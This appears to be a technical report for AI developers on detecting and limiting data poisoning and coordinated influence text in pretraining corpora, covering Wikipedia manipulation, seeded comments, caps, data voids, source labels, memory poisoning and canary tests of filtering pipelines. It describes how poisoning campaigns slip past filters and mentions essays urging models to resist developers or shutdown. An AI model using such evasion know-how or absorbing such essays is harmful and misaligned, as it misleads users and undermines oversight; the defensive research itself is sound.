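The developer also needs a list of unreliable domains. The most developed of Wikipedia's own lists, the English one, rates only a few hundred websites and is not machine-readable, according to Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*. The WikiSignals project is building a service with reliability data on more than 70,000 websites. Another option is to infer a domain's reliability from how editors use it across articles. A model by Mejova, Tizzani and colleagues (2024) does this with an F-measure of about 0.80 in English and other languages with plenty of data, but only 0.65 in languages with a moderate amount. That is accurate enough to choose which citations to check, but not to reject them automatically.

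### Edits that nobody reverts

Paid editing can last for years. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications had arranged covert edits for its clients. The Bureau said it had evidence of edits made for the firm between 2016 and 2024, some on behalf of the state of Qatar. It said a contractor had made many of the earlier edits. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, explains in the group's 2026 post on the story that small edits make a narrative credible because people hardly notice them.

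Waiting a week does nothing against edits like these. The edit history might still expose them, because an agency's clients have little else in common. A few accounts that repeatedly edit articles about a government, a billionaire and a mining company are as suspicious as unrelated websites that share a rare advertising ID. The score for rare shared values would also work on accounts, with articles in place of IDs. It would also flag volunteers with unusual combinations of interests, so a person would have to read the edits. An agency could avoid the pattern by using a separate account for each client, but it would then have to build a credible history for every account.

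Reverts can even work against a developer when one faction controls a whole edition. The best-known example is Croatian Wikipedia, where a group of administrators held control for much of the 2010s and gave articles on Croatian history a nationalist slant. The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's assessment of disinformation there in 2021. In an edition like this, administrators revert corrections and block the people who make them. The slanted text then looks excellent by every measure in the procedure so far, because it has stood for years and senior editors support it.

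Outsiders can't easily tell such a capture from an ordinary dispute. In April 2026, The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, covered the foundation's ban of six Serbian Wikipedia editors after a controversy over political bias. Other media mostly described the six as ultra-nationalists, but The Signpost found that they included both supporters and opponents of the Serbian government, as well as people who had rarely edited political articles.

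Comparing language editions is the most promising check here, because one faction rarely controls several of them. The developer could translate articles on the same sensitive subject, extract their main claims, and look for claims that one edition makes and the others omit or contradict. However, editions often disagree even when no faction has captured any of them. DFRLab found that Ukrainian Wikipedia uses words such as "invasion" and "war" where Russian Wikipedia is more indirect. A reviewer can use the comparison to find claims to check, but still has to decide which edition is right. The check also doesn't work for local subjects that only one edition covers.

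If reviewers conclude that a faction controls a Wikipedia edition, the developer can lower the weight of that edition's articles on history and politics and keep the rest. A nationalist administrator probably distorts chemistry articles much less. Keeping the other articles matters most in small languages, where Wikipedia may be a large part of the available text.

All these defenses depend on unpaid volunteers, and The Signpost also reported that the number of active Wikipedia administrators had fallen further. Reverts may therefore take longer now than they did in 2021 and 2022. A developer can measure current revert times from the same public edit histories.

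### Comments and forums

Most websites that accept outside text don't have an edit history comparable to Wikipedia's. Graf and colleagues propose three defenses for these sites but test none of them, so it is still unknown how much the defenses would help or how much text would be lost.

With comment-aware extraction, the developer could discard readers' comments or filter them separately and more strictly than the rest of the page. If the software recognized and removed 90 percent of comments, the chance that a seeder's comment enters the corpus would fall from 0.13 to 0.013 percent, and placing 250 documents would take about 1.9 million attempts.

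The software would have to recognize many page designs, and comments often contain useful text. Removing user posts would leave almost nothing of a forum, or of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that OLMo 2's final training mixes included in their high-quality portion. A developer could instead judge each post by its votes, the age of the account and the moderators' decisions. Seeders can create accounts that vote for each other, but that takes more work and leaves a pattern that links the accounts.

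The second proposal is to downweight or flag pages that let people post without an account. By the team's counts, these make up about 0.8 percent of crawled pages (23 percent of the 3.4 percent that have comment sections). Halving their weight would reduce the total text only slightly, but it would mostly affect blogs, where the owner writes most of the text. Downweighting only the comments would be fairer, if the extraction software can identify them.

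The third defense is to compare captures of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. The developer should compare the extracted text paragraph by paragraph, so that a new menu or advertisement doesn't count as a change. An exact comparison of whole files would discard far too much. When Carlini and colleagues checked an image dataset about five years after its first release, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Most of the changes were presumably harmless, such as resizing.

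Keeping only paragraphs that appear in two captures several months apart would give moderators time to remove seeded comments. But nobody removes comments from an abandoned blog, so a comment that has survived there for a year is no more trustworthy than a new one. The developer could check whether comments ever disappear from a site between crawls, which would suggest that somebody moderates it. The developer could also use the earliest capture of a page, before most of the comments arrived, but would lose any later corrections. For Llama 3, Meta instead kept the latest version of each page, which has had the most time to collect seeded comments.

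Comparing captures can also reveal coordination. If similar paragraphs appear in the comment sections of hundreds of unrelated sites between one crawl and the next, they probably have a common author. Page-level deduplication would miss them because the rest of each page is different. Searching only the new paragraphs for copies and rewrites would catch more of them, and would involve far less text than searching the whole corpus.

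Filtering comments would do little about the Pravda network's presence on other people's sites. For *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed pages that link to the network, one from each of 303 English-language sites. Only about 5 percent had the link in a peripheral place such as a comment section, while 81 percent cited the Pravda article as a credible source, including pages on The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. The sites' own writers had added those links, so the developer would have to check the citations, as on Wikipedia.

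Website owners can stop seeded comments before any crawler collects them, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues note that a few platforms such as WordPress run a large share of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings on those platforms could protect many sites at once.

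## Deciding what to drop, downweight, cap or label

Detection produces a list of suspicious hosts, clusters and passages, some of which are legitimate. The developer can remove an item, sample it less often, cap the number of documents from its operator or narrative cluster, or keep it and label its source for the model. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is and how much genuine text the corpus contains on the same subject.

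### Share of a topic and share of the corpus

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 9,000 seeded and 1,000 genuine documents on one subject. The seeded documents are 0.0009 percent of the corpus, which sounds harmless, but they are 90 percent of what a model can read about the subject. If n is the number of seeded documents, w their sampling weight and g the number of genuine documents, then

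seeded share of the topic = n × w / (n × w + g)

A cap replaces n × w with a fixed number of documents. The table compares the responses for this campaign and for one that publishes ten times as much.

| Response | Seeded share, 9,000 documents | Seeded share, 90,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Weight of 0.1 | 47% | 90% |
| Cap of 50 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Cap of 50, but the detector misses a tenth of the campaign | 49% | 90% |
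| Removal, but the detector misses a tenth of the campaign | 47% | 90% |

If a seeder has produced 90 percent of the material on a topic, a weight of 0.1 still leaves it with nearly half, and publishing ten times as much restores the 90 percent. Reducing its share to 5 percent by weighting alone would take a weight of about 0.006. A cap holds however much the seeder publishes, but only for documents the developer has recognized as one group. If the detector misses a tenth of the campaign's documents, removal and capping do no better than the weight of 0.1. Finding the whole campaign therefore matters more than how harshly the developer treats the part it has found.

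A fixed cap also fails when genuine text is very scarce. With only 20 genuine documents, a cap of 50 leaves a seeded share of 71 percent. It is better to start from the largest seeded share s that the developer will accept:

cap = g × s / (1 − s)

For a share of 5 percent, this allows 53 seeded documents when there are 1,000 genuine ones, but only one when there are 20. The weakness is that g, the number of genuine documents, has to be estimated, since a developer who knew exactly which documents were genuine wouldn't need a cap. A rough count of documents from operators with an established record may have to serve as the estimate.

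In Chinese web text, too, the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced was far more common in documents about political leaders and institutions than in the corpus as a whole. Even across the whole corpus, documents matching that text outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, so repeating Wikipedia a few extra times would not come close to balancing them.

It is less certain how closely a model's beliefs follow these shares. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data partly by how often each claim appears. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By that measure, a weight of 0.1 on 9,000 documents might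 be enough to prevent belief, and a cap of 50 would be ample. But fine-tuning on one claim is very different from pretraining, and many of the claims tested contradicted what the model already knew, whereas a claim in a data void would not.

Other evidence is less favorable to caps. In an experiment by Metales and colleagues, where the model reviewed claims repeatedly, cutting each lie to a single copy made little difference. Slocum and colleagues found that, for the more plausible claims, training many times on a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set. A cap should therefore limit how many times training uses a group's text, not just how many files the group has in the corpus.

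### Strong and weak evidence

Removal suits cases like the Pravda hosts, where investigators have several independent signs of a common operator and a person has checked them. Downweighting, capping and labeling need less proof.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Loss if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Several independent signs of a disguised operator, confirmed by a reviewer | The whole source |
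| Cap on an operator | Common ownership | Most of a large publisher's text |
| Cap on a narrative cluster | Many documents that tell one story | Mainly repeated versions of that story |
| Lower weight | A weak score from links or a classifier | Part of the source's influence |
| Label | A record of where the text came from | Little, since the text stays |

Capping a narrative cluster is the easiest option to defend because the developer doesn't have to accuse anyone. If 300 newspapers print the same agency story, a cap of 50 keeps the story and removes mostly repetition. The strictest cap keeps one report per chain of copies. The developer has to cluster by claim, not just by subject, or the cap will also discard independent reporting and rebuttals.

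Caps on operators remove more useful text, since a large publisher's articles mostly differ from each other. Li and colleagues found that public broadcasters with editorial independence supply 7.7 percent of the web pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, 6.8 percent in Māori and 6.4 percent in Scottish Gaelic. If one broadcaster published all those Māori pages, limiting each operator to 1 percent of a language would remove nearly 6 percent of all Māori pages, probably including some of the best. Capping an operator's share of each topic would do less damage than capping its share of the whole language.

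An operator's status can also change while its pages stay the same. In 2025, State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used to classify outlets, moved Voice of America's parent, the US Agency for Global Media, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58 percent of the 15.7 million English pages from US state outlets now count as controlled, while none would have under the previous year's classification. Any penalty or label should use the classification from when the page was published, so that a change of management doesn't count against articles written a decade earlier.

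Lowering the weight of a flagged group can be better than keeping or removing all of it, because neither the harm from seeded text nor the value of genuine text grows in proportion to the number of documents. If both did, and the group had a 30 percent chance of belonging to a campaign, the developer should either keep everything or remove everything, depending on whether the expected value or the expected harm was larger. In practice, the first few documents from a genuine source usually add more than the hundredth, and a few seeded documents probably do little harm where plenty of genuine text contradicts them. The same weak score can therefore justify a lower weight in a data void and no action on a well-covered subject.

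### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids as a problem for search engines, and Alyukov and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots that search the web. A recent test suggests the problem is still serious for these chatbots. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites, commissioned questions on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Two models each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

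| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

The figure of about 70 percent includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude presented a claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third. Both rates are far above the 5 percent in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, but every question here targeted a void. Answers to the same question also varied. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes found no evidence of the capture and sometimes stated it as fact.

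Both models searched the web, so the study can't show whether seeded text had reached their training data, but its test of a blocklist is still relevant to curation. GDI blocked 191 sites in Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers. The number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. But we would expect this result if the same claims were available from sites not on the list, as much of the Pravda network's material is. A developer who removes hosts from a corpus should then check whether the claims remain.

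Adding genuine text also reduces the seeded share. In the example with 20 genuine documents and a cap of 50, adding 100 more genuine ones would lower the seeded share from 71 to 29 percent. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organizations to fill voids in advance, and an AI developer could license or commission text in the same way. This works for neglected places, people and products, but less well for invented events, because reporters rarely write about a battle that never took place until the false story spreads.

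Alyukov and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the threat. A user sees a false claim from a void only if they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. That is a good reason to concentrate on voids where a wrong answer would do real damage, such as those about a medical treatment or a candidate in a local election, rather than police every obscure subject on the web.

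### Labels that the model sees in training

A label would let the developer keep doubtful text and let the model learn how much to rely on it. The best-developed version is metadata conditioning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put the host name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. The model could read the name but was not trained to predict it. The last 10 percent used documents without names, because a model that had always seen names did much worse when they were missing.

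A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tasks, compared with 55.7 percent for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to match it. The host names also affected the model's behavior after training. It answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site preceded the question, compared with 53.6 percent when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned to associate sources with different kinds of text, but that falls short of learning to disbelieve one of them.

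Scrambled host names worked about as well as real ones, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source, not from the meaning of the name. A campaign's 200 sites with one hidden owner would not be grouped together, because each site would carry a different label. A developer who has found the network could give all of them the same label.

Labels that rate quality look less useful than labels that name the source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference to training speed. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) offers a possible reason. In its controlled datasets, models that saw domain names learned on their own which domains were rich in knowledge, and stored more from them.

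Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested directly whether a model learns to discount a marked source. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. The model read statements about which alias stood for which person, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
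2. The model read new statements about new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers. The team then asked it about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions in line with the statements from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger in bigger models. It also grew as the tags predicted accuracy more reliably, so a model would learn less about the reliability of a site that mixes good pages with seeded ones.

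Labels look risky as a main defense for two reasons. When tags predicted truth very well, the model learned the reliable source's occasional false statements more readily than the unreliable source's true ones. A label could therefore increase the damage from a bad Wikipedia edit. In one test, statements with a completely new tag also had more effect than those with the reliable tag, and the team couldn't explain why. A new campaign site would have a new label, so the model would not have learned to discount it.

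Without training of this kind, who is speaking seems to have little effect on what models learn. Slocum and colleagues revised their false documents to cite real experts and institutions, invented ones or none, and the model believed the claim just as much in each case. Even when documents are explicitly marked as fictional, models fine-tuned on them still tend to absorb their claims. For now, a label is worth adding to text that the developer would have kept anyway, but it is not a safe substitute for capping or removing text from a known campaign.

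### An analogy from agent memory

Some AI agents store notes from earlier conversations and look them up later, so a false note can mislead them repeatedly. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested how well one such memory system copes with false notes. It used 120 questions, each with the answer hidden in about 250 stored exchanges. Karunanidhi had a language model write 360 short exchanges, three per question, that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language.

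The false entries made up 1.2 percent of the memory but 20 percent of what the system retrieved, because they reused the wording of the questions. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The system's content screening, which caught 83 percent of hidden malicious instructions in another test, refused none of the 360 false entries because their only fault was that they were false. Quality filters for training data also miss this kind of text.

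The system also ranked entries by where they came from. An entry's score was mainly its similarity to the question, multiplied by a weight, plus a trust value with a weight of its own. The gap in trust between an ordinary entry and one from an untrusted channel was 0.7, so trust could outweigh an advantage in similarity of up to

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

The default weights of 0.15 and 0.60 gave a margin of 0.175, smaller than the false entries' advantage of 0.32, and accuracy rose only from 0.300 to 0.317. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 0.475.

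However, the stronger setting worked by excluding all untrusted entries. When Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as untrusted and added no false entries, the same setting cut accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042. Karunanidhi concludes that limiting how much untrusted material the system may retrieve would be better than penalizing its score, but did not build or test such a limit.

The same failure would occur in any training corpus that gives unknown hosts a very low weight, even though a model blends its documents in training rather than picking out fifteen for each question. If the only good account of a subject is on such a host, the penalty removes it. A developer could guard against this by guaranteeing every topic a minimum amount of text, even if all of it comes from low-scoring sources.

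### Openly signed mass writing

A company, church, charity or individual can publish thousands of pages under its own name and say openly that they are meant for future AI models. Some of these pages may be about AI itself, such as essays on how a model should think about its own nature, its developers or being shut down. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that this kind of text can influence a model, but the full dose equalled about two million 2,000-word essays. Even the smaller dose that worked late in training is far more than one person could write, though one person could generate that much with a language model.

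One view is that developers should act only against deception and disguised coordination. All persuasive writing tries to influence its readers, and an author who signs their work does nothing dishonest by hoping that some of those readers are machines. The signature also lets opponents see who is publishing and respond. If a developer also judges which honest authors have too much influence, its own opinions can easily affect the choice. Reviewers can at least check for fake bylines, hidden ownership and copied text presented as independent reporting.

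The opposing view focuses on the effect on the model, which doesn't depend on whether the source is honest. Waight and colleagues argue that companies, interest groups and religious denominations, as well as states, can influence models through training data without intending to. In a comparison of 37 countries, they found that chatbots gave answers more favorable to the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but much of the text involved presumably came from outlets known to be state-controlled. Training also separates a text from its author, so the chatbot's user never sees a signature that would have put a human reader on guard. Slocum and colleagues' finding that named sources made no difference also supports this view.

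The second argument is right that disclosure does little to protect the model, but that doesn't justify removing honest work. A reasonable rule is to remove only deceptive work and apply the same topic cap to every author, whatever they say. An essayist with 9,000 pages on one subject would then have some of them in the corpus without supplying nearly all of its material on that subject. If the essayist split the work among false names to get around the cap, that deception would give the developer grounds to remove it.

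A neutral cap on operators would treat the BBC and RT alike, though only the BBC has editorial independence. Caps would also penalize expertise. If one entomologist wrote 400 of the 500 articles on a rare beetle, a cap of 50 per author would discard 70 percent of those articles. Caps are much easier to justify on disputed subjects, where other authors would give a different account, but then somebody has to decide which subjects are disputed.

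Writing about AI is the hardest case because the developer has a stake in it. An essay arguing that models should resist their developers might make a model less safe, but a filter for such essays could also remove fiction, safety research and criticism of the company. Developers have also begun to test their own documents that portray AI favorably. A developer that capped outside essays about AI but exempted its own would have the outsized influence that the cap is meant to prevent.

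## Testing the pipeline with planted canary documents

A developer can measure survival rates in its own pipeline by adding canary documents to the crawl and checking how many the pipeline lets through. These documents are harmless and uniquely identifiable. HalfLife did something similar with reader comments, and the approach also works for whole pages and for testing most defenses.

### Running the test

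1. Invent a subject, such as a dish, a company or a village, and check that its name appears nowhere in the crawl. Avoid real people, medicine and politics, so that a canary that slips through does little harm.
2. Write a baseline document, then make versions that differ from it in one feature.
3. Insert the documents at the crawl stage as raw HTML, each with a host and a date, so that they go through extraction like any other page.
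4. Search for the invented names after each filter and count the survivors. If the pipeline downweights documents, add up the survivors' sampling weights instead.
5. Delete the canaries before training, and search the final corpus again to make sure they are gone.

| Feature | Baseline | Variant | Defense under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host age | Domain registered ten years ago | Domain registered last month | Source weighting |
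| Wording | The same text on ten hosts | Ten rewrites or translations | Deduplication, narrative clustering |
| Number of copies | 1 | 10 or 100 | Deduplication, caps |
| Placement | A page of its own | A comment on an existing page | Extraction |

To vary host age, the developer also has to invent registration records, and links if the pipeline uses them. Testing a few combinations, such as rewritten text on a new host, is also useful because a pipeline might catch either feature alone but miss the two together.

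Canaries should look like ordinary text, since odd-looking ones only test whether the filters catch odd text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), Cui, Wei and colleagues had a language model write varied documents about "Heritage Pie", an invented Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya. The phrases in these documents were about as common and predictable as those in real web text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) similarly prompts a model for text that is unique but resembles the surrounding data.

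Invisible characters could also carry an identifier through the pipeline. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that only one of the cleaning pipelines it tested removed any of these characters. But some quality filters may give text containing them a lower score, which would distort the result, so a private list of invented names is safer.

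The test also needs a control group of real documents. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, one of the tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. It serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. When they ran its text through a reproduction of the pipeline behind FineWeb, 13.0 percent survived, compared with 8.7 percent of raw crawl pages. That gap may partly reflect language, since only 28.1 percent of the raw pages were in English. Genuine technical documentation, which is much closer to Poison Fountain's text in style, survived 0.3 percent of the time. Controls should therefore match the canaries in language, length and genre.

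Changing one feature at a time shows which rule is responsible for a loss. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of a crawler tarpit, a site that traps crawlers by generating an endless supply of linked pages. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9 percent of the rebuilt pages, but just 16.4 percent when the team changed only the punctuation. Adding more links made no difference to FineWeb, whose extractor discards lists of links. In the pipeline for C4, another open corpus, the added links cut survival from 49.2 to 28.6 percent.

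A filter late in the sequence only receives documents that the earlier ones let through, so the developer should also run each filter separately on all the canaries. It also helps to count tokens as well as documents, because the two measures can differ widely. *FLUX* (2026) reports removals at each stage of a web-text pipeline. Pages with too few words made up 71 percent of the documents that one group of rules removed, but only 8 percent of the tokens.

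### How many canaries to plant

If x of n canaries survive, the estimated survival rate is p = x/n, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 60 of 1,000 canaries survive, the rate is 6 percent, with an interval from 4.5 to 7.5 percent. The formula is unreliable when very few canaries survive. For 3 survivors out of 300, it gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3 to 2.9 percent.

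When no canaries survive, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true survival rate. If that rate is p, the chance that none of n canaries survives is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If none of 300 canaries survives, the true rate is therefore at most about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Even at that 1 percent limit, the Pravda network's estimated 3.6 million articles a year would put 36,000 documents into the corpus. A backdoor needed only 250. To be confident that fewer than that would get through, the developer would have to plant about 43,000 canaries and see the pipeline remove every one. A language model can write that many cheaply.

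These calculations assume that each canary passes or fails independently, but pages on the same host tend to share their fate. If each host has m canaries, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the intraclass correlation, which was roughly 0.5 for the quality scores that Ostendorff measured. With 300 canaries on only ten hosts, the effective sample size is about 19, and no survivors would mean only that the rate is probably below 15 percent. It is much better to give each canary its own host.

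Comparing two survival rates, p₁ and p₂, takes more documents. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a drop from 10 to 5 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or 432 canaries per group.

| Survival rate in the first group | In the second group | Canaries needed per group |
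|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.13% | 0.065% | About 36,000 |

A developer who wants to know whether a new filter helps needs far fewer canaries if the same ones go through the pipeline with and without it. Only the canaries that the two versions treat differently affect the result. If the new version removes six that the old one passed, and passes none that the old one removed, the difference is statistically significant. If the filter halves the share of canaries that get through, from 10 to 5 percent, a test with about 160 canaries has an 80 percent chance of finding at least six such canaries.

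### What outsiders can infer from a model

A developer can search the output corpus and know for certain whether each canary got through. Outsiders have to test the model instead. Measuring the model's loss on a text is more sensitive than a completion probe. The loss is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Training on a text lowers its loss slightly, but predictable text also has a low loss. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the main tests of this kind performed near chance. Some apparent successes came from differences between the training texts and the unseen texts used for comparison, which simple methods could detect without using the model.

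Random marks avoid this problem. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a long random identifier, in their test files so that developers can find and remove them. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly contained it, though perhaps not the test questions. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. A publisher adds one random string to many documents, then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on, say, 1,000 unused strings generated in the same way. If the model never trained on the documents, the published string will rank among the ten lowest losses only about 1 percent of the time, so the publisher knows the false positive rate in advance.

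The team checked that this works at scale on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's training data already contained hashes, random-looking strings that identify files, so the team didn't have to plant any strings.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted generated passages in public-domain books before CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained. Mapmakers used to catch copyists similarly, by adding fake streets. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) then fine-tuned the same model on traps that varied slightly from copy to copy.

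For *Hubble*, the largest controlled experiment, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on data in which they had planted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. Because they chose at random which texts to plant, the unplanted ones make a fair comparison group. The table gives results for their largest model and the other studies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

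| Study | Mark | Copies and result | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | 100-token passage in a book | 100 copies: AUC 0.64; 1,000 copies: 0.75 | Removing repeated passages would delete the traps |
| Wei, Wang and Jia | Hashes already in BLOOM's data | Reliable above about 90 copies | Not tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 100-token passage, slightly varied | 10 copies in fine-tuning: AUC 0.87 | A filter for repeated 50-token passages could miss them |
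| Cui and colleagues | Documents about an invented dish | 256 documents: significant in a small model | Two standard filters missed them |
| Wei, Godbole and colleagues | Templated biographies | 1 copy: AUC 0.57; 16 copies: 0.90; 64 copies: 1.00 | Planted after deduplication |

The number of copies needed varies so much because the marks, models and corpora differ. Longer marks are easier to detect, and one 128-character hash in BLOOM's data was detectable after only 12 occurrences. Larger models memorize text from fewer copies, but a larger corpus dilutes those copies. CroissantLLM was a small model trained on 3 trillion tokens, which made detection especially hard. It was also trained on each book twice, so 1,000 copies of a trap meant 2,000 exposures.

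In all of these studies, detection depends on repetition, which deduplication is meant to remove. If a pipeline reduces 256 identical documents to one, an outsider trying to tell whether the remaining copy is in the corpus can do barely better than guessing.

Deduplication doesn't catch every kind of mark. Cui and colleagues tested two common filters on a sample of 10 million tokens. The filter for exact repeats removed about half of the identical 100-token passages but missed the 10-character random strings and the varied documents about Heritage Pie. The filter for near-duplicate documents missed all three kinds of mark. Developers can treat this experiment as a small canary test, and its results agree with what Metales and colleagues found for rewritten news.

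How well a mark can be detected also depends on when it appears in training. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it. Text planted in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same amount spread over the whole run.

Many commercial chatbots don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate loss, but an outsider can still ask them questions about the planted documents. Cui and colleagues further trained OLMo-7B, an open model, on 100 million tokens of text plus 1,000 documents about a dish called Heritage Pie, then tuned it on trivia questions. The model named the dish's attributes correctly 76.5 percent of the time. The test was favorable because the planted documents made up at least half a percent of the text in the last stretch of pretraining.

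All this work assumes that the developer won't disclose the training data. Wei, Wang and Jia acknowledge that their method would otherwise be unnecessary. A developer could run the search on an outsider's behalf and report which canaries survived, without releasing the corpus.

Whether the canaries should stay in the corpus also depends on the purpose of the test. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* recommends leaving them in the final training run, because a privacy audit has to measure what that particular model memorizes. A curation test only requires checking the corpus, so there is no reason to train the released model on the canaries' invented facts. If the developer also wants to know how surviving text affects a model, it is better to test that on a separate small model. Related experiments on the same model can interfere with each other. In *Train Once,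 Answer All* (2025), changing how often one benchmark's questions appeared in training also changed the scores on other benchmarks.

### Simulated insertion or live planting

Inserting canaries into a saved crawl skips the crawling step, which can be a serious omission because it assumes that every canary would have been collected. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated text to crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl archived such text from only three of them, 564 distinct documents in all. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text by script, and one returned only "too many requests" errors.

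For the later stages, simulation seems fairly accurate. The team generated pages with Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit, and compared them with Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had really archived:

| Pipeline | Generated pages that survived | Archived pages that survived |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 5.6–6.7% | 3.0% |
| C4 | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| DCLM | 2.0% | 5.9% |

The rates differ by only a few percentage points, but for DCLM one is nearly three times the other, which would matter when estimating how many pages a seeder has to publish. The team also searched the released FineWeb corpus for two crawls in which Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. That fits the 3.0 percent estimate, but with so few pages it is compatible with any rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

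Planting canaries on the live web tests every stage of the pipeline, but it also pollutes other people's corpora. The developer can delete the canaries from its own training data but can't remove them from Common Crawl's archive or from every corpus built on it. A chatbot that searches the web could also present an invented company to a user as real. Planting comments on other people's sites is worse, because the owners have to clean them up. Graf and colleagues ruled out live tests because they could harm users or systems. They instead posted comments to copies of WordPress on their own machines, which confirmed that automated posting worked.

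Cui and colleagues defend hiding invented facts on web pages because human visitors never see them and only unauthorized scrapers take them. That defense may be fair for a publisher protecting its own articles, but it is weak for a curation test, because the pages would also reach crawlers that follow the rules and the researchers who rely on their archives.

A developer with its own crawler can avoid most of the damage by putting a few pages on a domain it owns, using robots.txt to admit only that crawler, and taking the pages down after the crawl. Crawlers that ignore robots.txt might still copy them. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can't keep a live test private, but the pages don't have to contain anything false. A page that openly describes the test and contains a unique phrase is enough to measure crawling alone. The developer can then multiply the share of pages crawled by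 the survival rate from simulated insertion.

Counting known Pravda articles or tarpit pages in the corpus also tests the whole pipeline, without adding anything to the web. But the testers don't control how these pages differ, so it is harder to tell which feature let a page through.

### Opponents who adapt

Canaries resemble the attacks the testers imagined, so a pipeline that removes every one of them may still admit a page that differs in a single respect, as the punctuation test suggests. Real attackers also keep changing their methods. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its text generator between February and June 2026, and a canary set written in January would have tested none of them.

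Failed tests are more informative than passed ones, because a surviving canary proves that the pipeline has a gap. Zhang and colleagues put documents from three published poisoning attacks through individual filters and whole pipelines, and the documents survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals. Poison Fountain's code passed a code pipeline 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for ordinary GitHub code, although reviewers found errors in two thirds of the samples they checked. Published attacks are therefore enough to show that those filters don't detect such content.

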